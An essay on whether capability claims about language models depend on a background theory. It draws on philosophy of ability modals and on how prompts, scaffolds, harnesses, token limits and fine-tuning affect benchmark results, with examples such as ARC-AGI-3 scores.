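# Whether Capability Claims About AI Models Depend on a Background Theory of the Model

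## What a capability claim says and how it could depend on a theory

A capability claim has the form "model M can do task T", where the task might be translating from Finnish, repairing a computer program or guiding a novice through a dangerous experiment. Developers, buyers and governments act on such claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that regulators use evaluations as evidence of a system's capabilities and risks, and that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act include standard tests.

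The evidence for a capability claim is usually a record of how many inputs testers tried and how many outputs were right. But someone who says that a model can do a task also expects it to succeed on inputs that nobody has tried, and that expectation rests on assumptions about how the model works. The *background theory* of a capability claim is the set of assumptions that link what testers saw a system do to what it would do in other conditions. It may be a worked-out scientific theory, but often it is a few habits of thought carried over from thinking about people or older software. The question is whether capability claims depend on such a theory and, if they do, what they need it for.

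Part of the difficulty is that "capability" has no single agreed definition, as Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. According to *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), evaluators commonly treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what they mean by the word.

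### A model that answers "57"

Suppose a user asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it correctly answers "57". Perhaps the model can add two-digit numbers in general, but the user has tried only one of the 8,100 ordered pairs.

Quite different processes would give the same answer. The model may be reproducing "23 + 34 = 57" from its training text. Or it may add the units and the tens separately and drop any carry from the units. This faulty method gives 57 here because 3 + 4 is less than ten, but for 27 + 38 it gives 55, where the right answer is 65. Over all 8,100 pairs it would be right 4,455 times, or 55% of the time. The model may also add in a way that works for every pair.

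Asking for 27 + 38 would expose the faulty method. It would do less to rule out memory, since the model may have encountered that sum too. To choose the next question, a tester has to consider what the model could be doing other than addition, and that depends on what sort of thing the tester takes the model to be. With a pocket calculator, for example, a tester would not need to consider memorised sums.

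### What the tester is dealing with

The models in question are mostly large language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a language model as an artificial neural network: layers of simple connected units in which every connection has a numerical weight. Training adjusts these weights, or *parameters*, a little at a time to reduce a measure of error. The network works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for each token in the vocabulary the probability that this one comes next:

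P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a list of probabilities for the next token. To produce text, separate software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. Picking the token is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. In the narrow sense, therefore, the model only gives "57" a probability, and the sampling procedure determines whether "57" is the answer given.

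Training on a vast body of text yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The *prompt* is the text that the model receives when somebody uses it. To turn the pair (23, 34) into a prompt, a tester has to put it into words, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many ways to do so. The model may also have a *scaffold* (or *harness*), which is software around it that feeds it inputs, manages its memory and lets it use tools. If one of the tools is a calculator, it matters a good deal whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with the calculator.

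Carro and colleagues distinguish the evaluated subject from its operational context. A tester identifies the subject by such things as its architecture, parameters and version, while the context includes such things as the temperature, tools and token limit. *Background conditions* are everything the tester sets and does not count as part of the model, including the prompt. *Elicitation* is the search for prompts, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance on a task.

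### From a task to a test

To test whether a model can add, a tester needs particular questions and a rule for what counts as success. The choice of these is the *operationalisation* of the task. A *benchmark* packages one such choice as a set of questions with a scoring method, so that different groups can run the same test. For addition, a tester could take pairs of numbers from 10 to 99 and mark the output right if it equals their sum. The tester would still have to decide whether, when the sum is 57, to accept "fifty-seven" or a page of working with 57 in the middle and 67 at the end.

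With vaguer tasks, the choice of samples can determine the result. Anwar and colleagues point to research on whether language models can reason about what other people believe, where different groups reached different conclusions depending on which samples they tested. Researchers usually settle such conflicts informally, by showing a surprising failure or by attributing a success to some peculiarity of the questions. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property its makers claim it measures, and this is far harder to establish for a task like deception than for sums.

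A model's answers can also fail to show what it is able to do. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call what a system is able to do its *competence* and what it does on a given occasion its *performance*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she grasps that others can hold false beliefs, because she did not understand the wording of the question. A base model may similarly fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence. For example, it might continue "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is 45 + 12?", as a page of school exercises would, and still make "57" by far the most likely continuation of "23 + 34 =".

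Success can also mislead, because a model may be right for the wrong reasons. Millière and Buckner therefore call performance at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further findings can overturn. But the distinction between performance and competence also depends on theory. Anyone who draws it must assume that some lasting condition of the model lies behind its various answers, and that testers can tell obstacles to showing a competence from the lack of one. If a child misreads an addition problem, most people would agree that the misreading is an obstacle and doesn't show that the child can't add. It is less clear whether a model that adds correctly only when the prompt contains three worked examples lacks the competence or needs the examples to show it.

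### How the claim goes beyond the record

A capability claim most obviously goes beyond the record when it covers *untested inputs*. Anwar and colleagues write such a claim as f|_A ≈ g, or "model f has capability g over domain A". Here g is a function, such as addition, and A is the set of inputs on which the model's outputs approximately match it. This notation is useful because anyone who uses it has to specify A. A tester could try every two-digit addition, but nobody can test all integers, or all programs that a customer might want, so testers need a reason to generalize from their sample. That reason could be a mathematical result about how smoothly the model's outputs vary with its inputs, but more often it is the belief that a system that handles the tested cases will handle similar ones.

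Two researchers may accept the same test score but expect different results on the next question, because their theories differ on which questions are like the tested ones. People who can count to 100 can also count to 83, and a tester may unknowingly assume the same of a model. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was markedly less accurate at a counting task when the right answer was a number that is rare in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. The result is old and tells us little about today's models, but it shows that a notion of similarity borrowed from people can fail for a machine. Millière and Buckner describe a continuing dispute of this sort. Sceptics hold that language models succeed on cases close enough to their training examples and do not generalise reliably beyond them. But the models also produce text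 that their training data did not contain, so they are not mere look-up tables.

The claim also extends to *other background conditions*. Suppose the tester has put all 8,100 sums to the model in the words "What is x + y?" and every answer was right. The tester has tried every input, but not the wording "I had 23 apples and bought 34 more", a sum in the middle of a long tax form, or a different temperature. There is no practical limit to the possible wordings. The tester also cannot require success in all of them, because fine-tuning may lead a model to refuse a request that it could have met. A benchmark would then record the capability as absent when, as Anwar and colleagues put it, intuitively it is not. How many conditions the model must succeed in for the claim to be true depends partly on what the word "can" holds fixed, which philosophers of language dispute.

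Last, the claim covers *other occasions*. If the model gives the correct answer, "57", a probability of 0.9, and the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, a single run will probably be correct, but the chance of ten correct runs in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The background theory is unusually good here because testers know that the weights do not change between runs. With every setting unchanged, they can treat repeated runs as draws from the same distribution. They could not safely do this with a schoolchild, who might tire or lose interest. The assumption fails if the developer replaces the model but keeps the product name, which is a reason to include the version in the claim.

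### Three kinds of dependence

Saying that a capability claim "depends on a background theory" can mean three things, and an argument for one need not support the others.

The most radical kind of dependence is *truth-dependence*, where a capability claim is true or false only relative to a theory of the model. The model that answers "57" would be able to add relative to a theory that treats its outputs as sums, but not relative to one that treats them as continuations of text, and there would be no further fact about which theory is correct.

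*Evidence-dependence* concerns only our grounds for a capability claim. Whether the model can add doesn't depend on what anybody believes about it, but a tester who has seen it get 200 sums right needs to assume something about how it would answer the remaining 7,900 to be justified in saying that it can add.

With *meaning-dependence*, the theory determines which property the claim is about. "Can add" may mean that the model's outputs match the correct sums over some range of inputs, or that the network contains a circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out a particular computation, for addition. Anwar and colleagues describe both conceptions, and a model has the capability under the second even if the circuit is never active. A model that developers had fine-tuned to refuse all arithmetic could therefore have the capability in the second sense but not in the first.

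A thermometer illustrates the difference between evidence that depends on a theory and truth that depends on one. Nobody can read a temperature off a column of mercury without assuming something about how mercury expands, so the reading counts as evidence only given a theory. That does not make the room's temperature depend on the theory. Meaning-dependence is also milder than it may sound. Two people who argue over whether the refusing model can add may both be right, each about a different property, and once they have said which property they mean, facts about the model determine whether each is right. Truth-dependence would remain even after they had agreed on the property.

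### Where the phrase comes from

Two arguments from twentieth-century philosophy underlie talk of this kind. The earlier one, about testing, comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis in isolation. One of his cases is Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the light vibrates parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if so, dark and light bands should appear in a certain experimental setup. None appeared, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also depended on other assumptions, including that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up that assumption. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975)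 separates two points in Duhem's conclusion, that experiments test only groups of hypotheses and that a failed prediction does not show which member of the group to change.

The same holds for the claim that a model can add, which is not enough on its own to predict that "57" will appear on the screen. The prediction also requires assuming that the prompt reached the model intact, that fine-tuning has not led it to refuse, that sampling did not pick an unlikely token and that the scoring program reads the reply correctly. If the screen shows "55", any of these assumptions may be false. Duhem limited the thesis. He thought that physiologists can set aside the theory they are testing when they reason directly about what they see, though they too rely on physics whenever they use a thermometer. Someone who counts right answers may feel more like the physiologist, at least until an answer is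 wrong and there is reason to suspect the scoring program.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the other argument, which is about reference, and the phrase "background theory" owes much to him. In his lectures "Ontological Relativity", published in 1968, he argued that asking what a language's words refer to makes sense only relative to some background language or theory. His best-known example is a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Everything the speakers do fits the translation "rabbit", but it would also fit "undetached rabbit part" if other parts of the translation were changed to suit. Similarly, a model's correct sums fit both the description "adds numbers" and the description "rearranges numerals by rules that happen to mirror addition".

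Philosophers often group Duhem and Quine together in a "Duhem–Quine thesis" about testing, but their points concern different kinds of dependence. Duhem's is about evidence, and it is compatible with there being a plain fact about whether the model can add. Quine's is about what words refer to. He also denied that any fact settles the choice between such translations, and a similar denial about models would lead towards truth-dependence. A tester can accept everything Duhem wrote about Wiener's experiment without accepting Quine's denial.

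## What the word "can" holds fixed

According to the most widely accepted account among philosophers and linguists, "can" describes what is possible given certain facts. A model may be able to add even if nobody ever asks it for a sum, so "the model can add" does not describe what the model has done or will do.

Lewis (1976) held that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which ones. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* uses this account to solve a puzzle about Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait for his grandfather the next year, meaning to shoot him. Tim can do it, because he has a good rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice. He also can't, because his grandfather lived until 1957. Lewis held that both statements are true because different facts count in each. Similarly, if the facts that count are about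 the larynx and the nervous system, Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape can't. If his lack of training counts as well, Lewis can't speak Finnish either.

Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, built a similar idea into a general theory of the two words, in which compatibility defines "can". "S can do A" is true if S does A in at least one possible situation that is compatible with the facts held fixed. In symbols:

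"S can do A" is true in w if and only if ∃w′ ∈ F(w): S does A in w′

Here w is the actual situation, F(w) is the set of possible situations in which the fixed facts still hold, and ∃ means "there is at least one". Holding more facts fixed makes F(w) smaller, so it may turn a true "can" claim into a false one but never the reverse.

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, argues that a pianist's trained hands and muscle memory make it true that she can play. Her ability doesn't consist in what happens in merely possible situations, which on his view are only a convenient way to describe what such features allow. In a language model, the weights take the place of the trained hands.

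Brian Garrett, in Organon F's *Special Issue on David Lewis's "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026), objects that it is logically possible for an ape with an ape's larynx to speak Finnish. The fixed facts must therefore include something about how larynxes work. The corresponding facts about a language model are easy to supply, because anyone who has the weights also knows the exact rule the network uses to compute its output from them.

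### One model under four sets of facts

Suppose a model adds any pair of two-digit numbers correctly if the prompt begins with three worked examples. Without the examples, it answers a question about a sum with another question. To exclude chance for now, suppose also that the software always picks the most likely token. The task is to get all 8,100 sums right.

| Facts held fixed | What happens in the situations left open | "The model can add two-digit numbers" |
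|---|---|---|
| The weights | The tester may use any prompt that does not give away the answer. With three worked examples, every sum is right. | True |
| The weights and a default prompt, "What is x + y?" | The model replies with more questions. | False |
| The deployed product, with its hidden instructions and filters | The instructions include the worked examples and the model produces the right sums, but a filter meant to stop leaks of passcodes deletes any reply that is only a number. | False |
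| The starting weights and a limit of 500 further training examples | After this brief fine-tuning, the model answers the plain question correctly. | True |

The first and last rows would differ for a model that drops the carry whatever the prompt, since brief fine-tuning might still help it. Schwarz finds the same variety in "Charley can play the piano". The sentence may be true or false of a trained pianist with a broken arm, depending on whether the arm counts. It may even be true of someone with a disability who has never had a lesson, if the speakers only want to know which instruments his disability would allow him to learn.

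So a customer who says the product can't add and an engineer who says the model can may both be right. In such cases, Lewis advises choosing one set of facts and keeping to it. Which set suits a given purpose depends on where one draws the boundary of the model.

Some uses of "can't" also depend on norms or goals. Schwarz discusses a parent who says "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children". The parent could physically come and leave the children alone. Following Kratzer's later work, Schwarz lets the context also rank the possible situations by how well they satisfy certain norms or goals, so that only the highest-ranked ones count. A chatbot's reply "I can't help with that" is often best understood this way. The weights may allow a correct answer, but the situations in which the model gives it rank low by the developer's rules. In that case, a tester who records the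 reply as a lack of capability has mistaken a "can't" based on rules for one based on ability.

We can also hold too much fixed. If the software always picks the most likely token, the weights and the full prompt determine the reply. Someone who holds all of that fixed will conclude that the model can do only what it does, and the distinction between competence and performance disappears. Lewis accuses fatalists of similarly counting facts that we normally ignore, such as facts about the future, and concluding that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. If a capability claim is to cover more than the test record, we have to let something vary.

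### The objection from luck

The standard account has the awkward consequence that any success, however lucky, proves an ability. The actual situation is always compatible with the facts about it, so it always belongs to F(w). If S does A, then F(w) contains a situation in which S does A, and "S can do A" is true. The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected in the 1970s that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it.

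The problem is worse for language models. A network of the usual kind gives every token a probability above zero, so random sampling could produce any text unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Even an untrained network with random weights could, by extreme luck, get all 8,100 sums right. When only the weights are held fixed, the standard account implies that this network can add, even if it never produces a correct sum.

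Schwarz responds by distinguishing two readings of ability. In his example, Maisy faces a safe whose combination, 448-961-5237, she does not know. She can dial those digits, which would open the safe. So she can open it *effectively*, meaning she can do something that in fact amounts to opening it. But she cannot open it *transparently*, because nothing she could decide to do would give her reason to believe that the safe will open. Likewise, a novice at darts can hit the bullseye effectively but not transparently. Schwarz thinks we usually have the stronger, transparent reading in mind.

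This reply keeps the formula and adds a restriction on what counts as doing A. Schwarz gives independent evidence that we make such restrictions. In his example, Tallulah's left arm is paralysed, and people would say that she can't move it, even though she could pick it up with her right hand, because they don't count that as the relevant kind of moving. A tester can similarly decide that lucky guesses, or answers copied from the prompt, don't count as adding. Transparency is harder to apply to a model, because it involves decisions and what they give the agent reason to believe, and it is doubtful that a language model has anything of the kind.

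Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, depart further from the standard account. Mere compatibility, they argue, is too weak for ability, which is closer to a guarantee of success if one tries. But "S would do A if S tried to do A" is not quite right either. A skilled golfer who misses an easy shot because of a gust of wind may still have been able to make it, since he only had to aim further to the right. They therefore let the agent try something other than A:

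"S can do A" is true in w if and only if ∃B ∈ Avail(S): S does A in closest(w, S tries B)

Avail(S) is the set of actions practically available to S, and the "closest" situation is the possible situation most like w in which S tries B. A small child who throws a dart at the board has no available action that would definitely lead to a bullseye, so it is not clearly true that she can hit one. They don't think it is clearly false either.

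Which actions count as available depends partly on what the agent knows. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a grid of 100 buttons, one of which wins Lizzie a prize, though she doesn't know which. From her point of view, she can't win on demand. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins may truly say that she can, because she only has to press it. The same ambiguity arises for a model if we treat the tester as the agent and prompts as the available actions. Suppose one of 100 prompts makes the model add correctly and nobody knows which. "We can get this model to add" is then true on the objective reading but not on the subjective one. A team that has tried twenty prompts without success may easily confuse the two readings.

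Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, asks why the inference from success to ability is so tempting if it is invalid. After a terrible player has hit the bullseye, it seems undeniable that he was able to hit it on that throw, and "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd. Against the inference, Boylan describes a player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and vice versa. The player knows that he will hit one half or the other. If success entailed ability, it would follow that he can hit the top or that he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true before the throw. If the board were divided into a million tiny regions, it would follow that he can hit a particular one of them, which would be an incredible claim.

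Boylan's solution is that ability depends on what an agent's available actions would settle. Roughly, "S can do A" is true if S has an available action such that, if S performs it, S *will* do A. A statement about what will happen is neither true nor false while the matter is open, so success does not strictly entail ability. After the throw the outcome is settled, which is why "he was able to" then sounds right. Kendrick (2025), in *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, suspects a simpler explanation, that "was able to" in such sentences just means "managed to". Either way, an evaluation report that says a model "was able to" solve a problem may establish only that the model solved it once.

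Kendrick also criticises the account of Mandelkern and colleagues. Because the account uses only one closest situation for each action, it implies that a compulsive gambler who must bet on the next card is either able to draw a red card or able to avoid drawing one, though he seems able to do neither. On Kendrick's own view, "can" requires an action that reliably leads to success, while "can't" requires that no available action could lead to success even by luck. A player who hits the bullseye one time in ten falls in between, so neither word seems right for him, although one reviewer of Kendrick's paper found "able" perfectly acceptable. For a model that gets one sum in ten right, reporting the rate would be better than arguing about which word applies.

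Philosophers developed all these accounts mainly with people in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) even reserves the word "ability" for agents. Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, disagrees and gives the example of an algorithm that is able to approximate the solutions of certain equations. He thinks the standard account should also require that success depend on the subject's own features. He imagines a mediocre darts player whose magician friend will guide the dart to the target as soon as the player throws it. The player cannot miss, but it still doesn't sound true that he is able to hit the target, because nothing about him makes any difference. For language models, this requirement seems the most useful reply to the objection from luck, because a tester can apply it without settling whether a model tries or decides anything. A random network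 that happens to print the right sums fails the requirement, because its success depends on the sampling. A model whose scaffold replaces every answer with a calculator's output also fails, although its success isn't due to luck.

### Generic and specific ability

A *specific ability* is an ability to do something on a particular occasion, and a *generic* (or general) ability is one not tied to an occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the generic ability to serve but not the specific one. Similarly, the model behind the passcode filter could add if the filter were not there, but it has no opportunity to show this ability in the product.

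Mandelkern and colleagues define the generic claim in terms of the specific one. "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue" means that, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, Mary has some available action that would lead to her doing it if she tried that action. Context determines what proportion is suitable and which situations are normal.

Almost all capability claims are generic, meaning that they cover a range of prompts and occasions. "The model can add two-digit numbers" is an example. "The model can give the right answer to 23 + 34 on this run, with this prompt" is a specific claim, and one run is a good test of it. When speakers say that a person can add, they share a rough idea of normal conditions, and they don't require the person to add while asleep or in the dark. There is much less agreement about whether a prompt with three worked examples or a high temperature is normal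 for a language model. Two testers may therefore agree on the result of every run and still disagree about the generic claim.

Philosophers also disagree about which kind of ability is more basic. Some hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to use it. Others hold that a general ability is just having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. If the first view is right, a tester has reason to look for a lasting feature of the network that explains its successes. If the second is right, a tester who has surveyed the circumstances well enough has nothing more to find.

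### Relative to facts, but not yet to a theory

A model may be able to add relative to some facts and not others, but the situation of the person asking can show which facts matter. The philosopher James Van Cleve, whom Garrett quotes, complained that on Lewis's account there would be no answer to whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, because he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others. But the man's predicament makes it fairly clear that he cares about facts such as how fast the crocodile is and whether there is a tree nearby. Similarly, a customer who wants to use a product for bookkeeping needs to hold its filters fixed, while a government worried that thieves might retrain stolen weights should not.

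Once the facts to hold fixed are chosen, the formula contains no theory of the model. Suppose one tester believes the model has memorised its sums and another believes it calculates them. They can still agree to hold fixed the weights and the default prompt, and to count any correct output as a success. Whether the model gets all 8,100 sums right under those conditions does not depend on which tester is right about how it works. Their theories matter when they have to predict sums they have not tried. If they decide to exclude lucky or copied answers, they also need some idea of how the model produced each answer. In these cases, the evidence for a capability claim depends on a theory of the model, and sometimes the claim's meaning does too. To show that its truth also depends on a theory, someone would have to argue that there is no fact about what the model would do, or about why it succeeds,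 apart from a theory of it.

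## Where the model ends and how much help is allowed

Testers who agree to hold "the model" fixed may still mean different things by it, because a language model is almost never used alone. Besides the sampling software, it needs a *tokenizer*, which cuts text into tokens. A commercial product usually adds hidden instructions (the *system prompt*), filters, storage for the earlier conversation, and tools. Any of these can change whether an answer is right.

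In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and so with the function that takes a list of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They treat everything else, including the sampling software that turns these scores into probabilities, as a background condition. On this view, the passcode filter only masks the model's ability to add.

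The boundary matters even for temperature. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the usual formula for the probability of picking token i is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the correct answer, "57", scores 2 points more than "67" and no other token has a realistic chance. The reply will be correct 88% of the time at a temperature (T) of 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. For Harding and Sharadin, these are three results for one model. If the temperature were part of the model, they would be results for three different models, and the 98% result at T = 0.5 would be no evidence of what the model at T = 2 can do.

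Their main reason for the tight boundary is that testers vary the surrounding software. Researchers have even improved a model's results on abstract puzzles by changing how text is split into tokens, although developers train each model with one fixed tokenizer. The tight boundary also lets testers examine token probabilities directly, without waiting for the software to select a reply.

### A rule for drawing the boundary

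Harding and Sharadin generalise this into a rule they call the fixed point perspective. To the extent that some part of the surrounding software stays the same across all evaluations of a model, they think it makes sense to count it as part of the model. They regard the choice of boundary as largely a convention, which should be judged by how useful it is for evaluation.

Under this rule, what belongs to the model depends on whose evaluations count. If an outside researcher can reach a commercial model only through its website, every test includes the same system prompt and filters, so these belong to the model for that researcher but not for the developer's staff, who can switch them off.

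Agents with complex scaffolds are harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin think that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains together many calls to a model, creates a new model. But testers also often vary complex scaffolds, and the fixed-point rule would then make them background conditions.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that require skills such as web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model ran with three scaffolds: a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder of two levels, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Some of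 the 28 points may also be due to tools, because the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but this did not hold in general.

By the fixed-point rule, Starace tested five models under three conditions each, and the best result for Opus is the best evidence of what Opus can do. If each complex scaffold creates a new model, Starace tested up to fifteen models, and the 28 points are a difference between two of them. Researchers call such a difference an *elicitation gap*, meaning how much more a better test would have brought out of the model. The term makes sense only if both results come from the same model.

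### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A more dramatic case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares how efficiently a player uses its actions with how efficiently people do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day and the same set of games:

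| Harness | What carries over from one move to the next | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for all developers | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own memory features | Also the model's hidden reasoning, with *compaction* of long conversations into a shorter form | 99.9% | $18,817 |

OpenAI had argued for these memory features five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also cut off the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000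 characters. OpenAI argues that the model should get credit for the higher score because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and uses both settings in its own products.

Astra's score of 62.7% supports the claim that it can learn unfamiliar games of this kind to that standard when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize uses this score to compare developers, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The score of 99.9% supports a claim about Astra together with OpenAI's memory features, a combination closer to what customers use.

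Anyone who credits Astra itself with the 99.9% has to believe that the adapter only keeps and condenses what Astra has worked out during the game, without supplying hints about the games or choosing moves. They also have to treat access to earlier reasoning as a normal condition for the model rather than as help. Treating access this way is partly a choice, but the comparison with people supports it, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next.

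The belief about hints is plausible because OpenAI built these features for general use. According to Noqta, a company blog, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet similarly allows general-purpose settings that are open to all users but not harnesses made to solve the benchmark. Still, ARC Prize cannot see the retained reasoning, and one of its results is hard to explain by retained reasoning alone. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, it has none to retain, so the gain must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Testing each feature separately would help settle this.

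Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. A widely repeated claim compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### More tokens, more attempts and other prompts

Like memory, a higher token limit can raise a model's score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied how many tokens a model could use on each task. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering,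 nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on just twelve problems. Newer models usually scored higher at the large limits, so a test with a small fixed limit may understate progress between generations.

The same researchers let models submit up to 999 answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts raised the first-answer score by 25.2 points when the software reported to the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it reported only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, a question counted as solved if any answer was right.

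With two-digit addition, this scoring would make the test worthless. The sums run from 20 to 198, so there are only 179 possible answers, and a model that can only count upwards would "solve" all 8,100 problems. McFadyen and colleagues partly guarded against this by leaving out multiple-choice questions and stopping runs in which a model kept giving equivalent answers. But the feedback still contributes to the score, because it shows the model when to keep looking. The 25.2-point gain therefore supports a claim about a model that has a reliable checker. A programmer with good automatic tests can provide one, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer usually can't.

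The wording of the prompt also affects results, and the best wording differs between models. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with an elaborate prompt full of constraints and 93 with a simple request to reason step by step. GPT-5 solved 97 with the elaborate prompt and 99 with the simple one. Differences this small could be chance in a sample of 100, but on the full set of 1,317 problems GPT-5 again did worse with the elaborate prompt, by 2.36 points.

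Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not neutral. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best, as one might let one person work in silence and another with music. This is the better way to find out what each model can do, but a common harness is better for choosing a model for a system that is already built.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or create one?

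Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a different model under Harding and Sharadin's definition. A success after fine-tuning is therefore not directly a success of the original model. But they accept that success after very little further training is indirect evidence that the original model could already do the task. They also suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

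This works best when there is a known obstacle. Suppose a developer takes a model that adds well and trains it to refuse all sums. If training on a handful of examples then undoes the refusal, those examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to add.

The earlier case of a model that answers the plain question correctly after 500 training examples is harder to interpret. The examples leave out at least 7,600 of the 8,100 pairs, so the model can't have memorised all the answers from them. It may have been able to add all along and only learned to reply in the right form, or it may have been able to add single digits and learned from the examples when to carry. A tester could train a network with random starting weights on the same 500 examples. If that network fails, the original model's earlier training must have contributed something, but this could still be less than the ability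 to add.

Another drawback of using computing power as a measure is that a model that learns quickly needs little training to acquire an entirely new skill. If fine-tuning with little compute always counted as revealing a capability, then the better a model was at learning, the more capabilities we would credit it with already having. The compute needed for fine-tuning does indicate how close a model is to a capability, which is what a government worried about stolen weights wants to know. But to conclude that the model had the capability before fine-tuning, we also need a theory of how fast it learns.

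Another approach looks at how often the model succeeded before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sorts tasks by the model's probability of success. A task is effectively impossible if that probability is below a tiny threshold ε, and feasible if it is at least a higher threshold δ. One could then say that training created a capability if it moved a task from impossible to feasible, and strengthened an existing one if the task started between the two thresholds. But someone has to choose the thresholds and the prompt, and it is hard to tell a very low success rate from zero. At a rate of one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

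Beth Barnes (2021), in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used a definition from a paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to be capable of a task X:

- People can make the model do X by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used, or by some other technique that draws on capabilities latent in the model and doesn't add new ones.
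- The model can do another task, Y, and we know that it needs to do X in order to do Y.

The first condition relies on the same distinction between revealing and adding that a tester would want it to explain. A commenter on the post suggested that fine-tuning might count as revealing if it was minimal, but admitted they had no precise definition of "minimal".

A commenter also asked whether the second condition can work for a model whose internals are unknown, arguing that we can never know from the outside that Y requires X. For example, a model could get every two-digit sum right by memorising all 8,100 answers, so its success wouldn't show that it can add single digits. The reply conceded that one needs some assumptions about what the model is doing internally, and added that a model might use a piece of knowledge in its plans yet be unable to state it even after fine-tuning, much as people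 can't always report what they know subconsciously. Someone then pointed out that doing arithmetic is not the same as outputting arithmetic. If so, failing to get an answer out of a model, even with fine-tuning, is weaker evidence against a capability than it appears.

### Dividing the credit

A tester who tries hard to bring out a capability may do the task for the model. Harding and Sharadin give this example of a prompt: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The reply "57" is correct, but the tester supplied it. The two authors exclude such cases by counting only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task.

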